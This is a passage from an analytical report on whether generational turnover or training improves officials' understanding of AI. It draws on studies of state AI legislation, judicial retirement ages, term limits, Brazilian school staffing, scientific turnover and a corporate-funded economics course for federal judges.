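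Repeated surveys help explain a change in opinion when a researcher can rule out some possible causes on other grounds. The local officials aged by only a year between the two waves, and few of them can have left, so neither ageing nor replacement could explain much of the jump in support for regulation. That leaves a period effect, and the release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. Over 20 years, a researcher cannot rule out causes this way, because ageing, replacement and events all have time to matter.

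Following the same officials for several years would also help. It would not show whether they changed because they were older or because AI was in the news, but an institution that only wants to know whether its remaining officials are learning does not need to separate the two causes.

### Who votes for AI laws

Legislative records include members who would never answer a survey. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues started from 181 AI bills that state legislators proposed between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law. They collected 3,003 final votes by individual legislators on about 30 bills from 2019 to 2022. Two coders separated the bills that protected consumers, for example by limiting facial recognition, from the rest, which mostly concerned economic development. The researchers then estimated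 how party, ideology, chamber, committee seats and state conditions affected the chance of a yes vote.

Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes on consumer-protection bills (84% against 99.8%), and conservative legislators were less likely to vote yes whatever their party. Votes on the other bills showed no clear pattern by party or ideology. Votes on AI bills also became more partisan over the four years. The statistical models leave out legislators' age, years of service and education, so they can't show whether younger members voted differently.

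Legislators on a committee responsible for the bill were more likely to vote for consumer protection, by about four points in one version of the model. They may have learned from the hearings, but members also ask for committees that deal with subjects they care about and tend to back bills their own committee has approved. Because Democrats were almost unanimous, it is hard to detect differences in knowledge from the votes.

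Even a unanimous vote may reflect knowledge that came from outside the legislature. Jacobson and colleagues traced how Idaho in 2019 became the first state to regulate software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. The original bill required these tools to be free of bias. Opponents doubted that the problem existed, and legislators disagreed about how to check for it. The sponsor, Republican representative Greg Chaney, settled for transparency, and the final version gave the public access to the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets.

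Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting and amending the Idaho bill. His members stood to lose business if courts used software to release more people without bail. The legislators passed a sensible rule, since a requirement to open a tool to inspection is easier to enforce than a requirement that it be free of bias. But some of the understanding behind it was Clayton's, so a researcher who counted the vote as evidence of the legislators' own understanding would overstate what they knew.

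Two bills in Colorado suggest that disinterested experts can also affect the outcome. In 2021 no academics testified on a bill about discrimination by insurers' algorithms, and the legislature passed it on a party-line vote. In 2022 all six academics who testified on a bill restricting facial recognition backed it, and it passed with more Republican support. However, ten insurance associations opposed the first bill or asked for radical changes, while only two witnesses opposed the second, so the academics may have mattered less than the lack of organised opposition.

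### Which states produce AI laws

The closest finding to a link between youth and AI lawmaking is about voters, not legislators. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution think tank, compared all 50 states on 385 AI bills. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to go with an outcome but doesn't estimate the effect of any one condition. Two combinations went with many AI bills: a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income per person with a Democratic governor.

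Massachusetts and Connecticut fit only the combination of income and governor, so a state doesn't need a young population to introduce many AI bills. A Republican-leaning electorate was associated with few bills on its own, whatever the population's age. An older population was associated with few bills only when the state also had low incomes or a Republican governor.

Denford and colleagues suggest that young electorates are more technologically literate and so encourage legislators to act. They didn't measure voters' technological literacy or legislators' ages. A state with a young population can elect an old legislature, and a state's age profile also correlates with factors such as the size of its cities and where technology companies locate. Their result is better evidence that young voters demand AI laws than that young legislators understand AI.

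In their next analysis, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues left out age and examined how income, poverty, party, the local business environment and the skills of the state's workforce relate to which bills pass. States with few technically skilled workers, or with a weak environment for new businesses, tended not to pass AI bills. Denford and colleagues suggest that legislators there have fewer local experts to consult. That would point to outside expertise rather than turnover, but their explanation is a guess.

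They also found that richer states had more failed bills, although richer states with Democratic governors had introduced more. A legislature that proposes 20 AI bills and passes one may understand the subject better than a legislature that proposes one and passes it, or it may only have more members who want publicity. Bills on how to govern AI systems and institutions were the most likely to pass (44 of 114 did). Many of these create the offices and procedures that a government would need to learn more about AI.

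*The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) compares the number of AI bills in 43 states during the 2023–2024 sessions with each state's legislative professionalism, an index of members' pay, staff and days in session. California, New York and Massachusetts scored high on the index and had many AI bills, while North Dakota and Kentucky scored low and had one AI bill each. Virginia ranked 33rd for professionalism but fifth for AI bills, and Texas ranked 24th and seventh.

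If staff and time are what matter, a state could improve its AI laws without replacing anyone. But Parinandi and colleagues found no clear link between legislative professionalism and either proposing or adopting AI laws after controlling for party control, the economy and other differences between states. Their data end in 2022, before the surge in AI bills, so their results may not conflict with Langehennig's. Langehennig's simple comparison also doesn't separate the effects of staffing and party, since eight of the ten least professional legislatures had Republican majorities.

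### Legislators who advise their colleagues

Legislators can also turn to the few colleagues who know a subject. Rutgers' *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) describes a 2020 study by Karen and Bret Bogenschneider, which found that state legislators trained in science, technology, engineering or mathematics often champion evidence-based policies and that colleagues trust them as sources on scientific matters.

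The Rutgers project planned to apply this to AI by expanding a database of scientists, engineers and health professionals in state legislatures, sending them short briefings on AI research, and then tracking the bills they sponsored, their committee work and their public statements. The August 2024 announcement of the plan included no results. The project would test whether technically trained members behave differently on AI, but not whether their advice improves what their colleagues do.

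If colleagues do rely on these members, a few newcomers could matter more than their effect on the chamber's average suggests. In the invented legislature of 200, if ten trained members each advised nine different colleagues, half the chamber would either have training or be advised by someone who does. That is an upper limit, because members may not trust advice from another party, and a person trained in chemistry or medicine knows how to weigh evidence but not necessarily how developers train an AI model.

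### Beyer, Obernolte and Bores

Individual careers show that each route is possible, but not which works best. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and former car dealer, entered the House in 2015. In 2022, aged 72, he began a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University, which he has pursued while serving in Congress. Few members of any age are inclined to take up university mathematics.

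Jay Obernolte, a California Republican born in 1970, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence from the University of California, Los Angeles, when he joined the House in 2021. He earned it in the 1990s, long before developers built the systems he now helps to oversee, and then ran a video game company. Most of what he learned about particular techniques is out of date, but his knowledge of how engineers build and test software still applies.

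In 2024 the House leaders of both parties set up a task force on AI, and Obernolte chaired it in only his second term. A task force cannot send bills to the floor, so he had much less power than a committee chair. But the role let the House use his knowledge without waiting for him to gain seniority.

Alex Bores, a computer scientist born in 1990, is the kind of newcomer that supporters of generational change have in mind. He worked in the technology industry before winning a seat in the New York State Assembly. There he wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. A version of it became law in 2025. He then ran for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler, who is in his late seventies, was giving up.

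The race became a fight over AI regulation. Shortly before the vote, Nichols's *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (2026) described Bores as one of two front-runners. A political committee with $100 million to spend on candidates who favour lighter regulation opposed him, while other groups with links to AI spent heavily in his favour. A Greek report, hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* (2026), put the total cost of the fight at $27 million. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won the Democratic primary in June 2026 (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026).

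Voters had many reasons unrelated to AI to choose among the candidates, so the result does not show that they rejected expertise. Lasher had worked for Nadler and had his endorsement, and the other candidates included a grandson of President Kennedy and a well-known critic of Donald Trump. Still, the seat is passing from an older politician to a younger one, but not to Bores, the candidate who knew most about AI. Bores could not seek re-election to the Assembly in the same primary, so New York's legislature will probably lose him as well.

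## Natural experiments in replacing officials

Natural experiments come closer to showing what replacement does to a whole institution than individual careers like those of Beyer and Bores can. The best-studied cases are courts that adopted a retirement age, legislatures that came under term limits, towns where the mayor's party changed, and scientific fields that lost a leading researcher. None involves AI, but in each case researchers measured what happened after people left.

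### How the comparison works

In 1947, seventeen American states required the judges of their highest court to retire at a fixed age. By 1994, another 14 had adopted a limit of 70, 72 or 75. Ash and MacLeod (2024) used these reforms as a natural experiment in *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of US State Supreme Courts*.

Comparing the reformed courts before and after would not be enough. Suppose later judges cited a court's opinions 200 times a year before its state adopted a retirement age and 260 times a year afterwards. Some of that rise may have happened everywhere, for instance because courts in general were writing longer opinions with more citations. If citations to courts in states without a reform rose from 200 to 220 over the same years, the best estimate of the reform's effect is 60 − 20, or 40 citations a year. These numbers are invented, but the method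 is standard. Economists call it difference-in-differences:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

A is the average for the affected courts and U the average for the unaffected ones, with subscript 0 for before the reform and 1 for after. Subtracting A₀ from A₁ removes anything permanent about a court, such as the size of its state. Subtracting the change in U removes whatever happened to all courts at once. The remainder is the effect of the reform, provided that the affected courts would otherwise have changed by as much as the others, a condition economists call parallel trends.

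The states adopted their rules in different years, so there is no single "before" and "after". In the working paper that preceded the article, Ash and MacLeod (2022) handled this with an equation:

y = αₛ + αₜ + ρM + controls + error

Here y is the logarithm of the citations to the opinions that court s issued in year t, so the result can be read as a percentage. αₛ is a constant for each court and αₜ is a constant for each year. M equals 1 in the eight years after a court's reform and 0 in the eight years before it, and ρ is the effect to be estimated.

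Nobody can observe how the reformed courts would have done without the reforms, but they were not already pulling ahead. The gap between reforming and other states did not change significantly in the eight years before a reform. Afterward, citations rose for several years and peaked in the seventh year at about 37% above the expected level.

### What changed on the courts

Ash and MacLeod collected about 405,000 signed lead opinions from 1947 to 1994 and the citations to them up to 2012. Their main measure is positive citations, in which a later judge relied on an opinion without criticising it or setting it aside. Such citations show that other judges found the opinion useful, not that the decision was correct.

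After a state adopted a retirement age, the average age of its working judges fell by two to four years and positive citations rose by about 25–30%. The estimated increase in citations ranges from roughly 20% to 39%, depending on which differences between states the equation controls for. The courts wrote more opinions, and each opinion probably also attracted more citations, though that estimate is less precise. Citations from other states, whose judges need not follow these precedents, rose by about a fifth, so the gain probably did not come only from lower courts citing decisions they had to follow.

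States chose when to adopt a retirement age, and a legislature might do so because it is unhappy with its court or while making other changes. Ash and MacLeod acknowledge that treating the timing as accidental is a strong assumption. They found no change in how often the US Supreme Court overruled these courts. Such reversals are rare, so this is weak evidence about the courts' mistakes, but nothing here shows that the reformed courts made fewer.

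### Why the courts improved

Ash and MacLeod tested the obvious explanation, that younger judges do better work, by comparing judges of different ages on the same court in the same year. In their quadratic model, each extra year of age changes the logarithm of a judge's citations by 0.0302 − 0.000632 × age. This change is positive until about age 48 and negative after that. At 61, the median age of working judges, citations fall by about 0.8% per year of age, and at 73 by about 1.6%.

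That decline is too small to fully explain the result. At about 1% a year, a court that becomes four years younger should gain about 4%. The reforms mostly removed the oldest judges, so a fairer calculation is five years at 1.6% a year, or 8%. That is only about a third of the reforms' estimated effect of about 24%. Both estimates are uncertain, and the low end of the range for the reforms' effect is about 10%, so age could explain more than a third.

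Judges who joined a court after the reform did no better than colleagues who served at the same time but had joined before it.

A more plausible explanation is that the reforms let chief justices choose which judges to keep. Chief justices could invite retired judges back with a smaller caseload, so retirement was often only partial. Judges who served to a later age tended to have more citations than their colleagues even without mandatory retirement, and this link was stronger with it, as one would expect if chief justices invited back the best judges. The number of judges at work also rose after the reforms, so some of the extra output came from having more people, although citations per judge rose too. But reforms in states with formal rules for bringing judges back had no larger effect than reforms elsewhere, which counts against selection by chief justices as the explanation.

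Most surprisingly, the judges who stayed also improved. Ash and MacLeod compared the same judges before and after the reform and found that their citations rose by about half to two thirds as much as the whole court's. These judges wrote more opinions without any fall in citations per opinion. Before the reform, they may have been quietly helping older colleagues finish their work. Or the court may have divided opinions equally, as the data suggest, and limited everyone's load to what the slowest judge could handle, leaving faster judges with spare capacity.

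In the replacement equation, this gain would appear as change among the stayers, even though turnover caused it. Crediting replacement only with the difference between newcomers and leavers would therefore miss a large part of the retirement rules' effect. If the leavers had been the colleagues everyone else consulted, the same calculation would miss a loss among the stayers.

### Whether the result holds for AI

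Ash and MacLeod argue that evidence from 1947 to 1994 still matters because the skills of judging are "relatively constant", whereas doctors and scientists work with technology that changes quickly. This assumption is fair for most of a state supreme court's work, such as contracts, property and criminal appeals. It is less safe for a case about whether a developer tested its model properly, where a judge may have to follow an argument that did not exist five years earlier.

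If the skills don't stay constant, the advantage of younger judges might be larger than the study found, because long experience would be worth less. But the replacements are not very young, since judges in the data typically joined their court in their fifties. A judge who takes a seat in 2027 at 55 probably finished law school in the late 1990s, and a law student who was 25 in 2025 will not be 55 until 2055. A retirement age therefore mostly replaces judges trained before modern machine learning with others who also trained before it.

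Citations would also be a poor measure of how well courts handle AI. The first appeals court to rule on a new question will attract citations because there is little else to cite, even if the judges misunderstood the technology. Later courts might correct the mistake over decades, but a study that counted citations after five years could rank the first court among the best.

The finding about the judges who stayed may carry over better, since it concerns time more than knowledge. In earlier work, Ash and MacLeod found that state supreme court judges who got a lighter workload used the time to write decisions that other judges cited more. Reading an expert's report on a model closely also takes time, so a court without a backlog is better placed to do it. But a court can gain time by adding judges or clerks, without making anyone retire.

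### Judges' retirement ages today

Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American politics, counts 31 states with mandatory retirement ages for judges, plus the District of Columbia. The Brennan Center counts 32 states, possibly including one that others treat as having no real limit, such as Vermont, where judges can serve until 90. Most judges leave before the rule would force them out. From 2019 to 2021, about a quarter of retirements from state supreme courts were mandatory, though the share rose in 2022.

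Some states have loosened their age limits for judges. Wisconsin dropped its limit of 70 in 1984. Pennsylvania's voters narrowly approved raising theirs from 70 to 75 in 2016, and Louisiana scheduled a vote on the same change for 18 April 2026. New York has kept a limit of 70 since 1869, and Ash and MacLeod doubt that one age could be right both then and now. Their results are better evidence for having a limit than for any particular age, because courts improved by similar amounts under limits of 70, 72 and 75.

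The Constitution lets federal judges hold office "during good behavior," so a compulsory retirement age would probably require an amendment. Ash and MacLeod suggest that federal courts could in the meantime make more use of senior status, which would relieve the oldest judges of the heaviest work while keeping them on the bench.

### Term limits and lost expertise

Term limits remove legislators because of how long they have served, whatever their age. In the early 1990s, 21 American states adopted them for their legislatures, most by popular vote. They are a useful natural experiment because legislators in most of these states did not choose the change. The limits first barred sitting members from re-election in 1996.

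John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and compared those with and without term limits. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006) reported that the limits had almost no effect on the demographic traits or ideology of the people who won office. This seriously undercuts the expectation that forced turnover will bring in a different kind of legislator. The same voters, parties and local careers produced both the old members and the new ones.

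Term limits did change legislators' behavior, leading them to pay less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns. Majority party leaders and committee chairs lost influence, while governors and state agencies gained it. The survey relied on legislators' own reports of who had power, and states where voters can pass laws directly may differ from other states in other ways.

Thad Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) compared how legislatures worked before and after term limits took effect. They became weaker in budget bargaining with governors and came up with fewer new policies. Both results fit the survey. A state budget is long and technical, the governor's staff prepare it every year, and a legislator needs several rounds of practice to know which numbers to challenge.

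Members of a term-limited chamber get little practice. With two-year terms and an eight-year limit, a quarter of the seats turn over at each election even if nobody leaves early. On opening day the members have served zero, two, four or six years, an average of three, compared with about nine in the US House. The most experienced members are about to begin their final term.

Term limits should damage some kinds of knowledge much more than others. By the earlier calculation, a legislator with a 95% chance of staying each year can expect 20 years of use from studying a subject now if the knowledge never expires. An eight-year limit cuts that to about 6.7. If 30% of the knowledge expires every year, as some facts about AI might, the limit cuts the expected use only from about 3.0 years to 2.9. A new member therefore has almost as much reason to learn what current AI systems can do as a colleague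 without a limit. The limit mainly weakens the reason to learn durable skills such as questioning an agency, reading a budget or spotting a loophole, which AI legislation also needs.

If AI expertise sits mainly in a governor's office or an agency, shifting influence there could produce better-informed rules, but the legislature would be less able to check them. Even after an excellent technical briefing from an agency, a committee of newcomers may not know what the agency left out.

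### Party turnover and Brazilian schools

Mayors in Brazil control many local jobs, so a new party in the town hall can replace the managers and ordinary staff who deliver public services. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco measured how this turnover affected schools.

Towns that change parties may differ in many ways from towns that don't, so the three economists focused on close elections. When the ruling party wins or loses by a handful of votes, the result is nearly a matter of luck, so towns where it barely won should otherwise be like towns where it barely lost. Comparing these towns as the margin shrinks towards zero is called a regression discontinuity design. It replaces the parallel trends assumption with a weaker one, that nothing else changes abruptly at the point where a party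 gains a majority. However, it estimates the effect only for towns where the vote was close.

Towns with a new party in office replaced more staff in several services, including both managers and ordinary employees. Test scores in the schools that the town hall ran were 0.05–0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 47th or 48th percentile. In the same towns, schools outside the mayor's control showed no effect. This helps rule out a local recession or a change in the population as the cause, since either would have affected both kinds of school.

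The effect on each child is small, but it reaches all of a town's pupils at once. It also shows that turnover can hurt an institution's performance even when the people who leave have no rare expertise. Head teachers and their staff know which pupils need help and how the school runs, and their replacements need time to learn this. Akhtari and her co-authors concluded that political turnover can harm public services when the bureaucracy has no protection from politics.

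Like a school, an agency that examines AI companies' safety reports depends on experienced staff. The agency needs people who remember what a company promised last year and how it answered earlier questions. When a school loses experienced staff, test scores measure the effect soon afterward. An AI regulator has no equivalent measure, so it could lose as much without anyone noticing for years. The mass departures from American agencies in 2025 raise this concern, although not everyone who left did so for political reasons.

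### Tests of Planck's principle

Planck thought that science had to wait for opponents of a new truth to die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea by examining what happened to biomedical fields after a leading scientist died while still active.

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite American life scientists, chosen for achievements such as large grants, heavily cited papers or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at a median age of 61. An algorithm then mapped the small subfields around each star's recent papers by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords. The researchers again used difference-in-differences, comparing 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

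After a star died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% compared with the control subfields, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by roughly 5%, too small a change to distinguish clearly from zero. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number of their least cited papers did not rise. Outsiders' papers also drew more on recent research and on ideas from outside the subfield.

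This supports part of Planck's claim, since the loss of a dominant figure opened the way to new work. But most of the entrants were working scientists from other fields, and only about 1% of the papers by non-collaborators came from people publishing for the first time. They brought fresh methods and sources to the subfield's existing questions but did not overturn its established ideas.

The stars had not blocked entry by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a National Institutes of Health panel that judged grant applications, and only three had recently edited a journal. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because competing with a famous expert looked unpromising. Their papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star who had been among the more highly cited, and by 4% after the death of one who had not. A star's surviving collaborators could still keep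 outsiders out. Where few or none of them sat on grant panels, outsiders' papers rose by about 14%, and where more of them did, there was no rise. These comparisons between subfields are correlations, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results even to other sciences.

There is a rough parallel in Congress. A long-serving committee chair may deter members with technical knowledge from taking on a subject, even without blocking them. The House's AI task force gave one such member, Jay Obernolte, room to work on AI anyway.

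Other researchers have tested whether older scientists accept new theories more slowly. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond dated British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and found only weak support for the idea. Scientists who still rejected evolution after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. Among the great majority who had accepted it by then, age had no bearing on how soon they did so. Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, describes a study of the written opinions of 78 scientists over the same decade, in which age made no difference. The two studies probably cover many of the same people, so they are not fully independent.

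In geology, older scientists were sometimes the first to adopt a new theory. Peter Messeri's *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) covers 96 North American earth scientists and the year in which each began to work on the assumption that continents move. Those who did so by 1963, when most geologists still thought the idea absurd, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Once strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, younger scientists converted faster, and the gap narrowed and then reversed. Messeri attributes the early pattern to risk, because supporting an unpopular theory can ruin a young scientist's career but is less dangerous for a senior one.

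All these tests follow theories that were eventually accepted. A theory that older scientists suppressed leaves no dates of acceptance to study, so the tests may make senior scientists look more open to new theories than they are.

Younger people have a clearer advantage in studies of whole literatures. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. The papers most likely to do so had a young first author, who usually does the laboratory work, and a more experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory. Sobchuk and Beheim analysed the topics of 23,162 English-language works of fiction from 1850 to 1940, and found that topics changed more through turnover among writers than through individual writers changing their topics. The arrival of new authors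 had almost twice the effect of the departure of old ones.

Fiction publishing is an imperfect comparison for legislatures, because publishers can add a new author without removing an old one. Congress has a fixed number of seats, so a new member can enter only when another leaves. Staff and advisers are more like authors, since an institution can add them without waiting for a vacancy.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a paper on how scientists responded to the rise of deep learning, supports a version of Planck's principle in which established figures slow the acceptance of new ideas more through their position and influence than through their age. That would help explain why the evidence on the geologists differs from the evidence on the biomedical stars. Some of the senior geologists used their security to take a risk, while the biomedical stars discouraged newcomers simply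 by dominating their field.

### Who leaves, who arrives and what knowledge stays

| Change | What decided who left | Who came in | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial retirement ages | Age | Judges no better than serving colleagues | 25–30% more positive citations |
| State legislative term limits | Length of service | People much like the leavers | Governors and agencies gained influence |
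| New party in a Brazilian town hall | Politics | The new mayor's appointees | Test scores 0.05–0.08 standard deviations lower |
| Death of a star scientist | Illness or accident | Researchers from other fields | 8.6% more papers by outsiders, 20.7% fewer by collaborators |

Mandatory retirement improved the state courts even though the new judges were ordinary, partly because it removed judges who were slowing down. Age was a reasonable guide to who was slowing down, but it is a much worse guide to who understands AI. If Congress adopted the age limit of 75 that some states set for judges, it would lose Roger Wicker, who doesn't use AI, but also Don Beyer, who is studying it. Term limits are worse still, because they remove members just as they become experienced.

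How an institution picks its newcomers can matter as much as how many it admits. Ash and MacLeod, in *The Performance of Elected Officials*, used the same state courts to compare ways of choosing judges. Judges picked on merit by expert commissions wrote better opinions, again measured by later citations, than judges who won non-partisan elections, who did better than those who won partisan ones. The commissions in that study were not looking for technical knowledge, but an appointing body could ask candidates for it, which voters in a party primary seldom do. Legislators are elected, so this remedy suits judges, agency heads and staff much better.

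The courts also kept some of their retired judges' knowledge by inviting them back with smaller caseloads. Chief justices could choose not to invite a judge whose work had declined, and a returning judge could help without holding up the others. Congress has no such arrangement. A retiring committee chair's successor may never have worked on the subject, and companies that want to influence the committee may then pay former chairs for their experience.

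## Judges who took economics courses

The closest precedent for teaching officials about AI is an economics course that almost half of American federal judges took between 1976 and 1999. The judges went away for two or three weeks to study a technical subject outside their legal training. Because they returned to the same courts, researchers can compare their rulings before and after the course, as Ash, Chen and Naidu did in *Ideas Have Consequences* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2026). Ash also co-wrote the study of judges' retirement ages.

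### The Manne programme

Henry Manne, a law professor, founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. It taught law and economics, which analyses legal rules by their costs, their benefits and the incentives they create. A typical question is how severe a penalty must be to deter an offence that the police rarely detect. Manne's Law and Economics Center ran the course, first at the University of Miami, then at Emory University and later at George Mason University in Virginia.

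Early courses lasted three weeks, with classes six days a week that started at nine in the morning and sometimes ran until ten at night or later. Later courses were shorter but always lasted at least two weeks. The lecturers covered supply and demand, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including many Democratic appointees. One was Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, who thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

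Exxon, Ford, General Electric, Pfizer and other corporations, along with pro-business foundations, paid for the course and for the judges' stay at a beachside hotel, where they could bring their families. Manne recalled writing to eleven major corporations and stressing antitrust, the law on monopolies and cartels. Each sent $10,000, ten of them within weeks. In 1980 a Washington Post reporter noted that the course's 105 corporate contributors were "almost always before a federal judge somewhere".

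Manne invited both liberal and conservative economists, but he gave the liberals less contentious subjects. George Priest, a regular instructor, said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Paul Samuelson usually lectured on personal investment, according to a former director, and Orley Ashenfelter on how the weather affects the price of wine, with a tasting afterwards. Milton Friedman always began with the case for legalising drugs.

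### Comparing judges with their earlier rulings

Appeals court judges who chose to take economics courses were already writing in more economic terms before they attended than colleagues on the same court who never did. Ash and colleagues therefore left judges who never attended out of their main comparison and relied on differences in when the others attended.

The admission rules made the timing of a judge's attendance partly accidental. The organisers invited every federal judge and filled places in the order applications arrived, partly because Manne did not want critics to say he was recruiting judges for particular donors. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for another session. Suppose two judges on the same court apply in 1979, and one gets a place that year and the other a year later. The second judge's rulings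 in the meantime are a good guide to how the first would have ruled without the course.

Among judges who attended, neither party nor earlier rulings predicted the year they went. Older judges tended to go sooner, so Ash and colleagues checked their results with controls for judges' decade of birth and other traits. The method can't rule out that judges applied when their views were already changing. It also gives no information about judges who would never have signed up.

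Ash and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as in the retirement-age study, but compared judges rather than courts. They included a constant for each judge, which removes permanent differences between judges, such as their politics, and a constant for each court in each year, which removes anything that affected a whole court at once. Courts assign most cases at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should receive similar cases.

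The data cover about 200,000 published appeals decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences that district judges passed between 1992 and 2003. Most of the estimates use far fewer, because they include only judges who took a course, and only their decisions within five or six years of it. These estimates use 5,267 opinions to study language, 2,639 votes in cases involving agencies, and 70,784 sentences.

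Ash and colleagues measured economics language by scoring how close each judicial opinion's vocabulary was to a list of typical terms, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". To judge closeness, they used software that learns from a large body of text which words tend to appear in similar contexts. Counting the listed terms would have given mostly zeros, because they are rare in judges' opinions.

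### What changed after the course

| Outcome | Estimated change within five or six years | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | 0.36 standard deviations more | Close to zero over whole careers |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 points more | Judges may already have been moving that way |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | 30 points more | Only 800 votes; 5 points over whole careers |
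| Prison after a conviction | 6 points more | Judges may already have been getting stricter |

The judges' language changed most before 1987, when few judges knew economics, by about half a standard deviation. They picked up economic concepts rather than methods. After the course they did not use more statistical or quantitative terms, and may have used fewer, even though it included the statistics classes that Ginsburg valued.

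Ash and colleagues counted votes in cases involving agencies that law-and-economics scholars had often criticised, such as the National Labor Relations Board and the Environmental Protection Agency. The estimated 16-point rise in votes against these agencies after judges attended the course is probably too high. Across all judges, 87% of votes went against the agencies, which leaves room for an average rise of only 13 points, though attenders may have started lower. In some versions of the analysis, attenders' votes against agencies were also rising in the three years before they went, so the course may have attracted judges whose views were already changing. Other versions don't show that earlier rise, and the estimated effect is still about 10 points when the comparison includes judges who never attended.

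The sentencing result is the most surprising, because the course did not emphasise criminal law. After attending, judges sent convicted defendants to prison more often and gave sentences about 20% longer, although the estimate for sentence length is less certain. The increase in the imprisonment rate is still 4 percentage points when the analysis includes judges who never attended.

Ash and colleagues found a rise of 8 points for non-drug crimes and a statistically uncertain rise of 5 points for drug crimes. They link the difference to Friedman's lectures on legalisation. This is plausible, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

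They also estimated how much the course contributed to the rightward shift in appeals courts, where the share of conservative votes rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. Their lowest estimate for economic cases is that the course made judges who attended 5 points more likely to vote conservatively. If that is right and 40% of appeals judges attended, the course would account for 2 of the 20 points, or a tenth of the rise.

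None of these outcomes shows whether judges understood their cases better. Judges in other circuits did not cite attendees' opinions more often after the course, although citations to state supreme courts rose when those courts adopted retirement ages.

### Whether colleagues learned too

A course would have a much larger effect if the judges who took it taught their colleagues. Ash, Chen and Naidu's 2017 draft reported that judges who sat with trained colleagues went on to use more economic language themselves. The published article's abstract doesn't mention this finding, and when Ash and colleagues tested for it in an appendix to the accepted manuscript, they reported "little evidence of spillovers". They also found none among judges who had sat on the same three-judge panel.

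The appendix includes one case in which a judge may have learned economics from a colleague who had taken the course. In 1981 Irving Kaufman, who had not taken it, wrote an appeals opinion with a long explanation of marginal cost. Another judge on the panel, Charles Brieant, had attended in 1979. But a single opinion cannot show where Kaufman learned his economics, and the statistical test is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect among colleagues.

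Another claim weakened between drafts. Ash, Chen and Naidu's 2022 working paper listed more lenient antitrust enforcement among the effects of the course, but the published abstract omits it, and the manuscript describes the antitrust results as mixed. Those results rest on only about 300 votes.

A court that wants its judges to understand AI therefore shouldn't send only two of them on a course and expect the rest to learn from them. Judges may be unusual in this, since they mostly write opinions with only their clerks, while legislators often ask a colleague who knows the subject how to vote.

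### Appeals in antitrust cases

Antitrust cases are a good place to check whether economics courses improve judges' decisions, because judges in these cases often have to choose between economists who disagree. *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) covers 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. Federal district judges wrote 641 of them, and the other 73 came from administrative law judges, who hear cases inside the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that enforces antitrust law.

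Baye and Wright called a case complex if the decision contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "econometrics", "regression" or "expert report", and simple otherwise. They counted a judge as trained if he or she had attended one of the Center's courses before the decision. They used an appeal by one of the parties as their measure of a poor decision.

Parties appealed 50.5% of complex decisions and 26.2% of simple ones. After Baye and Wright controlled for the type of case, the type of plaintiff, the court and the year, the difference fell from 24 percentage points to about 11. Parties appealed 22.7% of decisions by judges trained in economics and 35.5% of decisions by untrained judges.

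Most of that second gap is unrelated to training. Parties appealed 92% of the decisions by the Commission's own judges, none of whom had taken the course. Among district judges alone, Baye and Wright's figures imply appeal rates of about 23% for trained judges and 28% for untrained ones.

With the full set of controls, training was associated with an appeal rate about 10 percentage points lower in simple cases, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. There was no detectable difference in complex cases. Baye and Wright conclude that basic economics training helps judges with simple cases but does not prepare them for disputes between experts. However, trained judges wrote only 2 of the 78 decisions on mergers, the most complex type of case, so their data provide little evidence about the effect of training on those decisions.

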